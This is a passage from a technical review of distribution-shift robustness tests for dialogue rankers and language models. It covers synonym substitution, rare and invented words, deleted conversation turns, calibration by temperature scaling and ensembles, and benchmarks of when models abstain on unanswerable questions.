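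Temperature scaling, however, has a lower ECE than the ensemble at every degree, though the margin is only 0.001 at 15% and 40%, too small to rank the two there. Up to 30% replacement, its ECE stays close to the plain model's ECE on clean text, even though accuracy has dropped by more than 20 points. In a control series with common synonyms, described below, the ensemble's ECE is lower by 0.002 at 10% and 20%. But nothing in the data supports choosing the ensemble for its calibration alone, and it needs five times as much computation for both training and answering. Lee and colleagues did not try fitting a temperature to the ensemble, which might have combined the advantages of both methods.

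Dropout helps little here. It never improves on the plain model's accuracy and lowers it by up to 2.2 points. It reduces ECE at every degree of shift, but by less than the ensemble or temperature scaling does.

The order of the methods hardly changes from one degree of shift to the next. The ensemble always has the highest accuracy, and the plain model matches dropout or slightly beats it. On ECE, the order from best to worst is always temperature scaling, ensemble, dropout, plain model. A clean test and a single test at 50% would have given the same rankings, so the intermediate steps only add the shape of the decline.

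In the image experiments of Ovadia and colleagues, by contrast, temperature scaling performed worse than ensembles under heavy corruption. One possible reason for the difference is that the five dialogue models all start from the same pre-trained BERT. Their predictions may therefore differ less than those of networks trained from scratch, and an ensemble lowers its confidence only where its members' predictions differ.

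### Replacing words with high and low attention

In a separate test, Lee and colleagues kept the ratio fixed and varied which words they replaced. They sorted the words of each context by attention weight, divided them into five equal groups, and replaced words from one group at a time. The plain model's accuracy was 0.870 when they replaced words in the least attended fifth, then 0.868, 0.867 and 0.858 for the next three, and 0.803 for the most attended fifth. Replacing the most attended words therefore lowered accuracy the most, while results for the other four groups differed by only about one percentage point.

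All five test sets have 5,925 items, which makes this comparison cleaner than the main series, but the number of replaced words rises slightly, from 6.6 per item in the lowest group to 7.4 in the highest. In the main series, going from 10% to 15% adds 3.4 replaced words and lowers the score by 2.5 points, or about 0.7 points per word. At that rate, the extra 0.8 words would account for about 0.6 of the 6.7 points between the bottom and top groups.

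Calibration changes little from the lowest group to the highest. The temperature-scaled model's ECE is 0.014 in both, and the ensemble's rises from 0.018 to 0.023, while the plain model's rises from 0.043 to 0.067. Lee and colleagues take this as evidence that both methods calibrate the rankers effectively, which is fair for a shift this mild. The nominal replacement ratio is 20%, but the sets contain only about half as many replacements as the 20% step of the main series, presumably because many words in each group had no eligible synonym.

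Lee and colleagues do not specify in what order they picked the targets in the main series, or whether the edits are nested, but this test provides some evidence about the order. At the 10% step of the main series, with 7.3 replaced words, accuracy is 0.859, which is close to the average of the five attention groups (0.853) and well above the 0.803 of the top group. The main series therefore probably does not start with the most attended words.

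Attention may not reliably measure a word's importance. Serrano and Smith (2019), in *Is Attention Interpretable?*, changed the attention weights in trained text classifiers and observed the effect on predictions. They concluded that attention predicts a word's importance only noisily, and that rankings based on gradients sometimes predicted the effect better. BERT also has no single attention weight per word. The version used here has twelve layers with twelve sets of weights each, and Lee and colleagues don't specify which they used or how they combined them. The drop in the top group shows that their measure picks up something relevant, but not that the four lower groups are in the right order or that the top group contains the words people would find most important.

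### Different items at different degrees

The series is not paired, since the test set changes with the share of words replaced, growing to 6,609 items at 20% and then shrinking to 2,787 at 50%. Some items are missing at the low end, probably because 5% of a short context is less than one word. Items are missing at the high end because many contexts don't contain enough words with an eligible synonym.

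One can bound how much this distorts the curve. On clean text, the plain model gets about 697 of the 6,639 items wrong. If all 697 were among the 2,787 items that remain at 50%, the model would have scored 75% on those items before any edit, and the edits would have lowered its score by 31 points. If none were, the edits lowered it by 56 points. Provided that each item kept its ten candidates, the true drop is between these values, and the published difference of 45 points is roughly in the middle. Selection alone can't explain the decline, but it makes the exact shape of the curve uncertain between 40% and 50%, where more than half of the items disappear.

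Defining the ratio as a share of the *eligible* words (nouns, verbs, adjectives and adverbs) would avoid the problem, because every text that has eligible words could then reach every degree. However, a rate of 50% would change a larger share of some texts than of others. *Role-Aware Artificial Intelligence Across Augmentation and Automation in Human-Machine Symbiosis* (2026) uses this definition in a robustness test on AI-generated text, which also replaces words with WordNet synonyms at rising rates. Accuracy again fell gradually, on all datasets and with both language models in the test.

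Some of DailyDialog's test data also appears in its training set, which affects the starting point of the curve. In *An Empirical Study on the Overlapping Problem of Open-Domain Dialogue Datasets*, Wen, Luo and Mou (2022) compared samples, each consisting of a context and its reply, without regard to word order. They found that 23.15% of the test samples also occur in the training set. In *Information-Matched Auditing of Conversational Emotion-Shift Forecasting*, Wen, Zhang and Tan (2026) counted only whole dialogues that match exactly and found 134 copies in the test set. The overlap probably arose because several language-learning websites used the same teaching material.

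Copies can inflate a score a lot. When Wen, Luo and Mou trained a small model to write replies, its score for overlap with the real replies fell from about 34 to about 8 once they removed copies and near-copies from the test set. A ranker that has memorised a context with its reply has the same advantage, and replacing words in the context makes the pair harder to recognise. Some of the accuracy lost along the series could therefore come from losing this advantage. The effect is probably modest, because the rankers were trained on only one pass through the training set, whereas the reply-writing model needed many passes to memorise it.

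### The control with known words

Lee and colleagues built a *Known Word* series to check that unfamiliar words caused the decline. It uses the same procedure, but with replacements that occur more than 5,000 times in the training set. The two series have almost the same number of items and replaced words up to 30%, after which the known-word sets are somewhat larger.

| Words replaced | Accuracy, unknown words | Accuracy, known words | Loss with known words as a share of loss with unknown words |
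|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.859 | 0.868 | 75% |
| 20% | 0.790 | 0.814 | 77% |
| 30% | 0.688 | 0.720 | 85% |
| 40% | 0.544 | 0.603 | 83% |
| 50% | 0.441 | 0.505 | 86% |

At 50% replacement, the plain model loses 45.4 points of accuracy with unknown words and 39.0 with known ones, so about 86% of the loss occurs without any unfamiliar words. Most of the rise in calibration error also occurs without them, since the plain model's ECE reaches 0.213 with known words and 0.259 with unknown ones. The accuracy gap between the two conditions widens from 0.2 points at 5% replacement to 6.4 points at 50%. This would fit an effect of unfamiliarity, but a small one compared with the effect of replacing words at all.

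Lee and colleagues attribute the similarity of the two series to incorrect replacements in the control, which they say often corrupted the meaning of the context. This is very plausible, and the same must be true of the main series, which takes its synonyms from the same database without checking which sense of the word is meant.

Chiang and Lee (2022), in *Are Synonym Substitution Attacks Really Synonym Substitution Attacks?*, examined 26,600 words that an attack program had replaced with WordNet synonyms to mislead a news classifier. Only 20.2% of the replacements matched the sense of the original word, while 75.4% matched a different sense of it. In their example, "recommend" in "I highly recommend it" can become "urge", which is a synonym only when someone recommends a course of action. The share of mismatched replacements may be lower in the dialogue series, because an attack program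 keeps the replacements that cause errors and because Chiang and Lee relied on software to identify the senses. But the dialogue series excludes replacements that appear in the training dialogues, which removes many of the ordinary synonyms that would have fitted.

Human judgements also suggest that WordNet replacements often fit poorly in context. In *BERT is Robust! A Case Against Synonym-Based Adversarial Examples in Text Classification* (2021), raters scored word pairs from several attack programs, with and without the surrounding text. The WordNet-based program scored about as well as another program when raters saw only the two words, but its score dropped when they also saw the surrounding text. Its synonyms were often related to the original word in a way that was wrong for the sentence.

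*Double Perturbation* (2021) reports a more favourable result, with human annotators judging that 85% of the original examples kept the same sentiment after a synonym substitution. However, a text can lose much of its meaning and still be recognisably positive or negative. Picking the reply to a particular question about a car requires more of the original meaning, and a context in the 20% set contains 14 replacements on average. Lee and colleagues report no test of how well people choose among the ten replies after the edits, so an unknown part of the decline may come from dialogues that no longer make sense.

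The control's threshold of 5,000 occurrences is another weakness. The DailyDialog training set contains about 87,000 turns of roughly 14 words each, so a word that occurs 5,000 times makes up about 0.4% of the text. Only a few dozen English words are that common, and most are grammatical words such as "the" and "you". "Cheap" and "car" have no synonym in that group, so the procedure would have to replace other words instead. Yet the control replaces 14.2 words per context at the 20% step, exactly as many as the main series. Either the threshold was looser in practice or many of the known-word replacements were very poor.

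The 86% figure therefore doesn't reliably separate the effect of damaged meaning from that of unfamiliarity. Unfamiliarity accounts for more than the remaining 14% if the known words fit their sentences even worse than the unknown ones, and for less if they fit better. A better control would replace the same words in both series and use only synonyms that match each word's sense in its sentence.

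The replacement words are "unknown" only in the sense that they are missing from the DailyDialog training set. BERT was pretrained on books and encyclopedia articles, where "inexpensive" and "motorcar" may well have appeared many times. It also splits uncommon words into shorter pieces that it has seen before, so no replacement is completely new to it. But seeing a word in pretraining doesn't guarantee that BERT can use it. *Rare Words* (Schick, 2019) tested how well BERT captures the meaning of words without any fine-tuning and found that it still struggled with rare ones despite its huge training corpus. The replacements in this series are thus a mixture of words that BERT handles well and words that it handles poorly. To separate them, one would have to sort the replacements by their frequency in BERT's pretraining text, or use invented words that no training text can contain.

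## Rare and invented words as tests for large language models

Lee and colleagues could call a word unknown because they could search the whole DailyDialog training set. Hardly anyone outside the company that built a current chat model can do this for that model, because its training text covers much of the web and is rarely public.

Even with a searchable copy of the training text, it is easy to misjudge what is new. *Detectable Only Where It Is Confounded* (2026), a study of how to tell whether a model has trained on a given text, changed a word in each of twelve famous lines and searched an index of the training text for the edited versions. Two of them turned out to be variants that people had actually written. The search also misses paraphrases, because it finds only exact copies.

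Newer models, like BERT, read words in pieces, so even a made-up word is partly familiar to them. *Pseudowords as probes* (2026) gives the example of an invented word that GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, splits into "mes" and "etta".

Testers therefore use indirect signs that a word is absent from the training data. Some choose words by how often they occur in large text collections. Others use newly coined words and compare their dates with the model's training cutoff, or use *pseudo-words*, random strings that look like words but have no meaning.

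### Grammar tests with rarer and rarer words

BLiMP, the Benchmark of Linguistic Minimal Pairs, consists of sentence pairs that differ in one point of grammar. A model is right if it gives the grammatical sentence the higher probability, so random guessing is right half the time. Most words in BLiMP are common. In March 2026, White and Arase rewrote the pairs with words of chosen rarity to create FreqBLiMP, which they describe in *Large Language Models Are Robust to Low-Frequency Words in Grammatical Evaluation*.

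They measure rarity on the Zipf scale, which is logarithmic:

$$\text{Zipf}(w) = \log_{10}(\text{occurrences of } w \text{ per million words}) + 3$$

A word at Zipf 5 occurs about 100 times per million words, a word at Zipf 3 once per million, and a word at Zipf 2 once per ten million. White and Arase give the example pair "Irene hired that man" and "Irene hired those man". Replacing "hired" and "man" with words between Zipf 2.2 and 3.0 produces "Irene revitalized that procurator" and "Irene revitalized those procurator", which keeps the contrast between "that" and "those".

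The program replaces all eligible nouns, adjectives and verbs, but leaves names, adverbs and irregular verbs unchanged. The degree of shift therefore depends on how rare the new words are, while the share of replaced words stays roughly constant. About 97.5% of the swaps succeed in every band, so the design is nearly paired. White and Arase tested Mistral-7B and three of Meta's Llama models, with 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters. The table gives accuracy in per cent.

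| Words in the test sentences | Llama 1B | Llama 3B | Llama 8B | Mistral-7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original BLiMP | 80.4 | 79.6 | 79.7 | 81.8 |
| Common (Zipf 3.6–5.0) | 73.8 | 72.7 | 72.5 | 75.3 |
| Rare (Zipf 2.2–3.0) | 72.8 | 71.5 | 71.7 | 75.6 |
| Very rare (Zipf 1.2–2.0) | 71.9 | 70.5 | 70.8 | 74.9 |

White and Arase conclude that the models' grammatical judgements are relatively robust to rare words. The three swapped sets support this, since scores drop by only 0.4 to 2.2 points from common to very rare words. The swap itself lowers scores by 6.5 to 7.2 points, even when the new words are common. Frequency can't explain that loss, because the original sentences mostly fall into the common band too. White and Arase attribute it to less natural sentences, and faulty swaps may also contribute. The common band therefore serves as a control, and its result is much like that of the known-word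 series in dialogue.

The probability that models assign to the sentences as a whole falls steeply as the words get rarer. This is expected even of a perfect model, which would rate "procurator" below "man" because rare words are by definition less probable. Only the comparison within each pair shows whether a model handles grammar worse when the words are rarer.

*FreqBLiMP* (White and Arase, September 2026) is a larger version. It generates new sentences from BLiMP's templates instead of swapping words in finished ones, and has 1,000 pairs for each of 67 kinds of contrast in each of three frequency bands, which differ slightly from the earlier ones. Seven base models, which have had no training as chat assistants, lost between 0.6 and 2.6 percentage points from the common to the very rare band. A larger size did not guarantee a smaller loss. Gemma-4-31B lost the most (78.6% to 76.0%), while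 the much smaller Qwen2.5-7B lost the least.

The results behind these averages differ by type of contrast. The median change was a gain of 0.4 points for word forms, such as agreement between "these" and a plural noun, but a loss of 2.7 points for syntax and 2.8 for semantics. The losses were largest where the right choice depends on the particular word. One pair with very rare words is "These enterprisers were lugged by the gasman" and "These enterprisers were lolled by the gasman". To choose correctly, a model must have learned that people can lug something but can't loll it.

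The two versions report conflicting results for grammatical agreement. In March, agreement between determiners and nouns had the largest decline of all, 3.6 points, but in September agreement held up well. Faulty swaps may have caused part of the March decline, but the models and the bands also changed between versions.

A model can pass most of these tests without knowing what the rare words mean. "Those procurator" is wrong because "procurator" has no plural ending, which a reader can see without knowing the word. FreqBLiMP therefore tests grammar and gives only weak evidence about whether a model can follow an instruction or answer a question that contains rare words. The Zipf values also come from general text collections, so a word that is rare there may be common in a particular model's training text.

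### When the meaning of the rare word matters

*LongTail-Swap* (Algayres, Saint-James and colleagues, 2025) avoids the problem of unknown training data by testing small models trained on only 10 or 100 million words. It groups the nouns and verbs in that text by how often they occur, from once to more than 512 times. One task tests meaning by exchanging words between sentences. A model should prefer "The cat is sleeping on the mat" to "The boat is sleeping on the mat". Another tests agreement, where a model should prefer "The strategist analyzes" to "The strategists analyzes".

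Accuracy on meaning fell by 32 points from the most frequent to the rarest words for the models trained on 10 million words, and by 29 points for the others. Accuracy on agreement fell by 13 and 8 points, respectively. Algayres and colleagues suggest that a model can check agreement without identifying the word if it processes the plural "-s" as a separate piece. These models have only about 125 million parameters, so the size of the drop is weak evidence of how much accuracy would fall in current models. But as in FreqBLiMP, rarity lowers accuracy most when the task depends on information about the particular word.

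In *We're Calling an Intervention*, Srivastava and Chiang (2024) tested how much additional training a model needs to cope with new vocabulary. They altered English Wikipedia sentences in nine ways, removed one word from each sentence and had BERT fill the gap. They fine-tuned BERT on 264, 2,641 or 26,415 sentences with the same alteration and tested it on 931 others. The table shows BERT's accuracy in per cent for four of the alterations.

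| Alteration | No fine-tuning | 264 sentences | 2,641 sentences | 26,415 sentences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Similar consonants swapped ("boots" to "poodz") | 2.6 | 3.4 | 15.3 | 18.8 |
| Every letter moved on by one ("boots" to "cpput") | 2.3 | 5.6 | 8.7 | 9.5 |
| Words replaced by narrower terms ("boot" to "buskin") | 0.1 | 2.0 | 9.5 | 29.6 |
| Words replaced by their opposites | 0.2 | 2.6 | 19.1 | 29.6 |

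The last tenfold increase in data adds 20 points with narrower terms but at most 3.5 with altered spelling. Srivastava and Chiang conclude that models can adapt to new words and new senses given enough examples, but that more data helps little with altered spelling. They suggest that BERT has no access to the letters inside its word pieces. When they kept the normal spelling but gave BERT each word as separate letters, its accuracy kept rising with more data, to 26.5%.

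The scores near zero probably result from the test's design, because BERT fills the gap with the ordinary word when the expected answer is its opposite. Each figure also comes from a single run. The experiment only partly tests new words, since "buskin" and the opposites are existing English words in unusual places.

Srivastava and Chiang varied the proportion of altered sentences in the fine-tuning data, but always applied the full alteration to the test sentences. Altering all of the fine-tuning sentences gave accuracies about 4.2 points higher on average than altering half of them.

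### New words in questions and passages

Newly coined words let testers choose vocabulary that a model has had little chance to learn. *KoAGE* (Kim, Jeon and Lee, 2026) collects and dates 4,271 entries for new Korean words. Five models could define only 13–30% of the words from the last year of their training data, yet they could infer a word's meaning from one example of its use. On *CNeo-Bench* (2026), which covers 4,759 new Chinese expressions, the best model scored 67.74% at writing definitions. These scores measure vocabulary, not how much a new word in a question lowers the chance of a correct answer.

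In *When Local Definitions Are Missing*, Wu and Xiao (2026) made up vocabularies for a trading desk and a restaurant group and wrote four-option multiple-choice questions, each about one term. The term was an invented word, a common word with a new meaning, or a common word with its usual meaning. When no definition was given, DeepSeek V4 Flash got 25.3% of the questions about invented words wrong, compared with 14.8% for common words with their usual meanings. For GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's flagship model, the error rates were 12.7% and 4.2%.

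Redefined common words caused far more errors, 44.2% for DeepSeek and 36.5% for GPT-6 Astra. A series ordered by word frequency would put these words at the familiar end, although they are the hardest. In the first section's terms, they are closer to concept shift than covariate shift, because the word stays the same but its correct meaning changes.

The models' confidence did little to predict these errors. When Wu and Xiao compared DeepSeek's wrong and right answers on redefined words, the wrong answer had the lower stated confidence 46% of the time, where chance is 50%. Including the definition in the prompt raised DeepSeek's accuracy across all the invented vocabularies from 69.9% to 96.6%, so the model could mostly use a new meaning once it had one.

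The low error rates for invented words should be treated with some caution. Guessing without knowing what the words meant would give a 75% error rate, so the questions evidently contain clues. Wu and Xiao acknowledge that their method of drafting questions can leave such clues. Another reason for caution is that a language model wrote the answer key. When two models checked 20 of these questions against the sources, both supported the key on 18.

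In *The Astonishing Ability of Large Language Models to Parse Jabberwockified Language*, Lupyan and Yang (2026) replaced nearly all content words in 150 passages of fiction, screenplays and speech with invented words. For example, "A boy walked into a store to buy some gum" becomes "A throse clirsed into a ghoathe to glarn some scrill". They asked OpenAI's GPT-5.1 to translate the passages back into ordinary English, and a program scored how similar each translation was to the original. The average similarity was 0.59, compared with 0.43 between a translation and a random passage of the same genre. Only models trained to reason before answering did well, and base models could not do the task at all.

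Memory explains some of the best results. The passage from Dickens's *Great Expectations*, which was in the training data, reached 0.99. But an unpublished student essay reached 0.92, while a Wikipedia excerpt on the same topic reached 0.54. Across nine pairs of this kind, texts from the training data averaged 0.69 and unpublished ones 0.61, but nine pairs are too few to tell whether that difference is real.

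The invented words apparently contributed little. When Lupyan and Yang replaced every content word with "BLANK", leaving only endings such as "-ed", the average similarity was still 0.59. Removing capital letters and numerals from the version with invented words lowered the average to 0.48. GPT-5.1 evidently relied on what remained of the original text. The experiment therefore tests reconstruction from grammar and layout more than the ability to cope with unknown vocabulary.

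Lee and colleagues raised the share of synonyms in controlled steps, but none of these experiments does the same with invented words. *Scale, Drivers, and Limits of Representational Alignment Across Large Language Models* (2026) describes three conditions as "graded", but each replaces exactly one noun, verb or adjective per sentence, and the next step replaces all content words. It also compares the models' internal representations, not their answers.

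Lupyan and Yang report a short series of this kind, though they don't present it as one. Similarity is 0.59 when only content words are replaced with nonsense, 0.56 when auxiliary verbs such as "can" are replaced too, and 0.50 when prepositions are also replaced. Each step adds a different kind of word, so the decline may come from the loss of prepositions in particular rather than from the growing share of nonsense.

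Two passages with the same share of invented words can differ greatly in difficulty, depending on which real words remain. In *The unreasonable effectiveness of pattern matching*, Lupyan and Agüera y Arcas (2026) tested OpenAI's o3 model on a Reddit post only a few days old, whose writer wanted to know whether a Dutch breakfast bacon is safe to eat raw. From a version full of invented words, o3 worked out that someone was unsure about a food from a grocery store, but it took the food to be MSG, a flavour enhancer. When the researchers restored the word "Netherlands", o3's reconstruction was close to the original, except that it was about beef.

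## Removing earlier turns or needed facts from the context

In their second series, *Insufficient Context*, Lee and colleagues removed whole turns of the conversation without changing the wording of the rest. They again had the ranker pick the real reply out of ten candidates, and compared the same four methods as in the synonym series.

### Deleting the oldest turns first

At each step, the procedure deletes the oldest remaining turn, so the ranker always receives an unbroken stretch of conversation that ends just before the reply.

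In an invented conversation in a shoe shop, the assistant offers to help, the customer asks for something to wear on a trip to Norway, the assistant asks for a shoe size, and the customer answers "42". The assistant brings a pair of brown boots, and the customer says, "They pinch a little. Do you have anything bigger?" The real reply to these six turns is "Yes, I'll bring you a 43." The first deletion removes only the offer of help, the second removes the mention of Norway, and the fourth removes the size. After the fifth, the ranker has only the customer's last turn, in which "they" could be boots, gloves or glasses.

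Lee and colleagues define the degree of shift as the share of turns they delete. In their example, they delete the first two of five sentences and call this 20%, when it is 40%. The error doesn't affect their results, which they report for zero to five deleted turns out of six.

The test set has 2,370 items with six turns of context each. Every item appears at every degree, so this series is paired, unlike the synonym series. This series is also nested, because each step keeps the earlier deletions.

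The figure of 2,370 is surprisingly high, though, because 1,000 test dialogues can contain at most 1,000 replies with exactly six turns before them, one per dialogue. The set therefore probably includes later replies whose context Lee and colleagues had already cut to the last six turns. If so, some items lack the opening of their conversation even before any turns are deleted, and the series slightly understates the total loss.

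### What the ranker loses at each step

As a control, Lee and colleagues tested the rankers on contexts that were short to begin with. For example, a reply to the opening turn of a conversation has a complete context of one turn. The table compares the plain model's accuracy on these contexts with its accuracy after deletion. The ECE columns refer to the deletion series.

| Turns left | Accuracy after deletion | Accuracy, naturally this short | ECE, plain | ECE, temperature scaling | ECE, ensemble |
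|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 0.893 | 0.908 | 0.033 | 0.014 | 0.015 |
| 5 | 0.885 | 0.894 | 0.040 | 0.013 | 0.022 |
| 4 | 0.873 | 0.884 | 0.047 | 0.017 | 0.025 |
| 3 | 0.852 | 0.904 | 0.057 | 0.026 | 0.033 |
| 2 | 0.825 | 0.887 | 0.063 | 0.024 | 0.035 |
| 1 | 0.742 | 0.886 | 0.093 | 0.031 | 0.056 |

The first deletion lowers accuracy by less than one point, and the last lowers it by more than eight. The last deletion also removes half of the remaining context, compared with a sixth for the first. In a two-person conversation, the last deletion removes the replying speaker's previous turn, which is plausibly a strong clue to their reply.

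Even a single turn is enough for 74% of the items. Most of the wrong candidates are off topic, so a ranker can match "Do you have anything bigger?" to a reply about sizes without the earlier turns that show what the customer is trying on.

The best explanation for the decline is that the deleted turns contained information the ranker needed, whereas an opening turn usually makes sense without anything before it. Length doesn't explain the decline, because accuracy on naturally short contexts stays between 0.884 and 0.908 with no clear trend, and their ECE at one turn is 0.035, about the same as on the full test set. Lee and colleagues don't give the sizes of these control sets, but each can have at most 1,000 items, so the uncertainty is at least two points either way. The 14-point gap at one turn is far larger than that.

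Confidence again falls more slowly than accuracy. If the plain model's calibration errors are all overconfidence, its average confidence falls by 9 points, from about 93% to 84%, while its accuracy falls by 15 points. The methods rank much as they did with synonyms. At every step, the ensemble has the highest accuracy (76.2% at the last step) and temperature scaling has the lowest ECE.

The plain model had an accuracy of 0.738 and an ECE of 0.095 when a quarter of the words were replaced with unfamiliar synonyms, and an accuracy of 0.742 and an ECE of 0.093 when five turns were deleted. The model was therefore about equally overconfident under these two very different shifts when they reduced its accuracy to about the same level. At milder degrees, deletion produced a slightly higher ECE than synonym replacement for the same accuracy.

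### Earlier experiments with shortened and scrambled context

Researchers had been shortening the context of language models for some years, mostly to find out how much of it the models use. In *Sharp Nearby, Fuzzy Far Away*, Khandelwal, He and colleagues (2018) gave a language model only the words just before the one it had to predict, varying their number from 5 to 1,000. The model was an LSTM, an older kind of network that reads text in order and keeps a running memory. They measured *perplexity*, the exponential of the NLL. A perplexity of 30 corresponds to the uncertainty of choosing among 30 equally likely next words.

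Adding context beyond about 150 words in newspaper articles or 250 in Wikipedia articles lowered perplexity by only about 1%. Shuffling the order of all words more than 50 words back had almost no effect, but replacing those words with random text did have an effect.

Khandelwal and colleagues also controlled for the number of words deleted, which many later deletion studies don't do. Deleting all nouns, verbs, adjectives and adverbs more than five words back raised perplexity by about 65%, while deleting the same number of words at random raised it by 17%. Most of the increase therefore came from which words were deleted rather than how many.

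Sankar, Subramanian and colleagues (2019) applied ten such changes to conversations from DailyDialog and other datasets in *Do Neural Dialog Systems Use the Conversation History Effectively?* They tested models that write replies instead of ranking them, and measured how much the perplexity of the real reply increased. The table shows results for two of their models on DailyDialog and on MutualFriends, in which two people chat to find out which friend they have in common.

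| Data and model | Perplexity, full history | Without the first turn | Without the last turn | Only the last turn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DailyDialog, transformer | 28.73 | +0.27 | +2.43 | +3.28 |
| DailyDialog, LSTM with attention | 29.65 | +0.32 | +4.84 | +4.76 |
| MutualFriends, transformer | 10.63 | +0.12 | +0.81 | +20.11 |
| MutualFriends, LSTM with attention | 10.60 | +0.08 | +1.35 | +32.13 |

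Sankar and colleagues conclude that the models leave much of the available information unused. Shuffling the words within every turn raised the transformer's perplexity on DailyDialog by only 0.15. But a small effect can also mean that the reply doesn't depend much on what the experimenter removed. On MutualFriends, where the speakers gradually narrow down the possible friends, keeping only the last turn roughly tripled the transformer's perplexity and quadrupled the LSTM's. A deletion curve therefore depends on the conversations as much as on the model, and Lee and colleagues' curve may start slowly simply because everyday small talk depends little on its opening.

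All three of these studies altered the context only during testing. This mixes two possible causes of a higher error, because the altered text contains less information and is also unlike anything the model saw in training. O'Connor and Andreas (2021), in *What Context Features Can Transformer Language Models Use?*, separated the two by training a new model for each alteration. Every model had the design of GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, and learned from Wikipedia articles. They computed how much of the benefit of 512 extra words or word pieces disappears when those words are altered:

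$$\text{information removed} = \frac{L_{\text{altered}} - L_{\text{full}}}{L_{\text{none}} - L_{\text{full}}}$$

Each $L$ is the NLL of a model trained and tested on that version of the context. A value of 0 means that the alteration removed nothing useful, and 1 means that the altered text helped no more than having no extra text.

Deleting every word except the nouns removed only 20% of the useful information for predictions soon after the altered stretch, and keeping the verbs as well reduced the loss to 13%. A model trained on ordinary text made much worse predictions when the same deletions were applied only during testing. Much of this harm came from the unfamiliar format rather than the missing words.

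The same objection applies to the dialogue ranker. Every one-turn context in its training data was the opening of a conversation, so a single turn from the middle was a new kind of input. This may account for some of the 15 points it lost. Training a second ranker on conversations with their openings removed would show how much, because any remaining loss would come from the missing information.

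### When the right response is to ask

After four deletions in the shoe shop example, the remaining text doesn't show that the customer needs a 43, so a good assistant would ask which size the customer is wearing. This makes little difference in the ranking test, because that question isn't one of the ten candidates. But a chat model that writes its own replies can ask it, and its reply will be scored as wrong if the test compares it with the original one.

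Accuracy can be higher for the worse model when deletion removes facts that the questions depend on. Suppose that 60 of 100 questions lose the fact they need, and two models answer the other 40 correctly. On the 60, the first model guesses and is right 9 times, while the second responds each time that it can't tell. The first has an accuracy of 49% and the second 40%, although the first gave 51 wrong answers and the second gave none.

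Testers count *abstentions*, responses in which a model declines to answer, points out what is missing or asks for it. The usual score is abstention recall, the share of unanswerable questions on which the model abstains. A model that never answers has perfect recall, so testers also need to check how often it abstains on questions it could have answered.

For *AbstentionBench*, Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) assembled 20 datasets with more than 35,000 unanswerable questions. They made three of them by removing everything before the final question in mathematics and science problems, and kept the originals for comparison. Two models with extra training in step-by-step reasoning abstained 24% less on average than the models they were built from, and often invented the missing details. Raising the reasoning limit for one of them from 512 up to 4,096 tokens improved its accuracy on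 answerable problems but left abstention the same or made it worse. Another language model judged which responses counted as abstentions and agreed with human labels 88% of the time, so small differences between models mean little.

A model should easily notice when the whole context is missing. In *Missing Premise exacerbates Overthinking*, Fan, Li and colleagues (2025) instead removed a single condition from each problem. One problem is to find how many metres James runs in a week if he runs three sprints of 60 metres, three times a week. Removing any one of these numbers leaves the problem without a definite answer. They altered 582 such problems from GSM8K, a collection of school mathematics problems, and had people discard those that could still be solved. The table gives the average response length in tokens and the share of altered problems on which the model abstained.

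| Model | Length, original problem | Length, condition missing | Abstained when condition missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 212 | 202 | 46.9% |
| Gemini 1.5 | 156 | 103 | 54.5% |
| o1 (reasoning) | 348 | 838 | 55.7% |
| o3-mini (reasoning) | 384 | 1,516 | 23.7% |
| DeepSeek R1 (reasoning) | 1,226 | 3,246 | 16.5% |

These models almost never abstained on the original problems, so they abstained on the altered ones because of the missing condition. Fan and colleagues conclude that models without reasoning training cope better with missing premises. Most of their results fit this, but o1, a reasoning model, abstained more often than any other model in the table. Missing conditions are also harder to notice in harder problems. On 58 altered competition problems, the abstention rate fell to 15.4% for GPT-4o and 3.8% for DeepSeek R1.

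Reasoning models often detect that something is missing. According to Fan and colleagues, they tend to detect the gap early but then keep going, rereading the question and guessing at what the user meant. Kirichenko and colleagues found expressions of doubt in the reasoning, followed by a definite final answer. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) reports that such models internally distinguish solvable from unsolvable problems but don't abstain on the unsolvable ones. *Beyond Solving Math Quiz* (2025) includes cases where DeepSeek R1, given a problem without a stated goal, made one up in the first paragraph of its reasoning and then solved for it.

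All of these models date from 2025 or earlier, so their abstention rates are weak evidence about current models. A test from August 2026 suggests that models still answer when context is missing, but that doing so isn't always a mistake.

### Checking that the needed fact is really gone

Each of these abstention scores depends on the altered question being unanswerable, which is often hard to establish because a model may have learned the answer in training or be able to infer it from the remaining context.

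*Sufficient Context* (Joren, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) studies missing context in systems that retrieve documents and then have a language model answer from them. A context counts as sufficient if it contains enough to support a plausible answer to the question. Gemini 1.5 Pro sorted the items by this rule and agreed with human labels on 93% of 115 difficult cases. In one standard set of questions that require several facts, 55.4% had insufficient context.

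The models still correctly answered 35–62% of the questions with insufficient context. Sometimes they had learned the answer in training, and sometimes they could guess because the question was yes-or-no. In other cases the context supplied one of the two facts needed and the model knew the other. If models abstained whenever their context was insufficient, they would lose all of these correct answers.

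Adding documents also made models abstain less often. Claude 3.5 Sonnet abstained on 84.1% of the questions without documents and 52% with them, and Gemini 1.5 Pro went from 100% to 18.6%. Some of this drop is appropriate, since the documents answer some of the questions. But the models gave a wrong answer in many cases where the documents were insufficient, and Joren and colleagues suspect that any context makes a model more confident.

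In *Load-Bearing Context* (August 2026), Majmudar and Filatova tried to determine before testing which questions would lose needed information if an example were deleted. They used 53 puzzles from the United Kingdom Linguistics Olympiad. The puzzles give an average of 16 example sentences in an unfamiliar language, with English translations, and ask the solver to translate new ones. For each example, they counted the questions that need a word found only in that example. In a puzzle on Pali, an ancient Indian language, only the third example contains the word *hoti* ("is"), which two questions require.

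In 46 of the 53 puzzles, at least one example was indispensable, while the other seven could lose any single example without harm. Each puzzle was then shortened in two ways, by removing either a randomly chosen example or the one that the most questions depended on. Three leading models were told to abstain if the information was insufficient. They rarely did, and they often still answered correctly when an indispensable example was missing.

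A model could have remembered those correct answers, since the puzzles are published, or legitimately inferred them. The count treats every string between two spaces as a separate unit, so it misses cases where part of a lost word survives inside another word. Majmudar and Filatova therefore don't claim that the damaged questions are impossible to solve. A model that can still work out the answer isn't at fault for failing to abstain, so only wrong answers to damaged questions count clearly against it.

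### Taking information away in steps

The abstention studies either compare an intact item with one damaged version or sort items into two groups. Joren and colleagues cut their documents to 10,000, 6,000 and 2,000 tokens, but only to see how many questions still had sufficient context. They left a graded score for sufficiency to future work.

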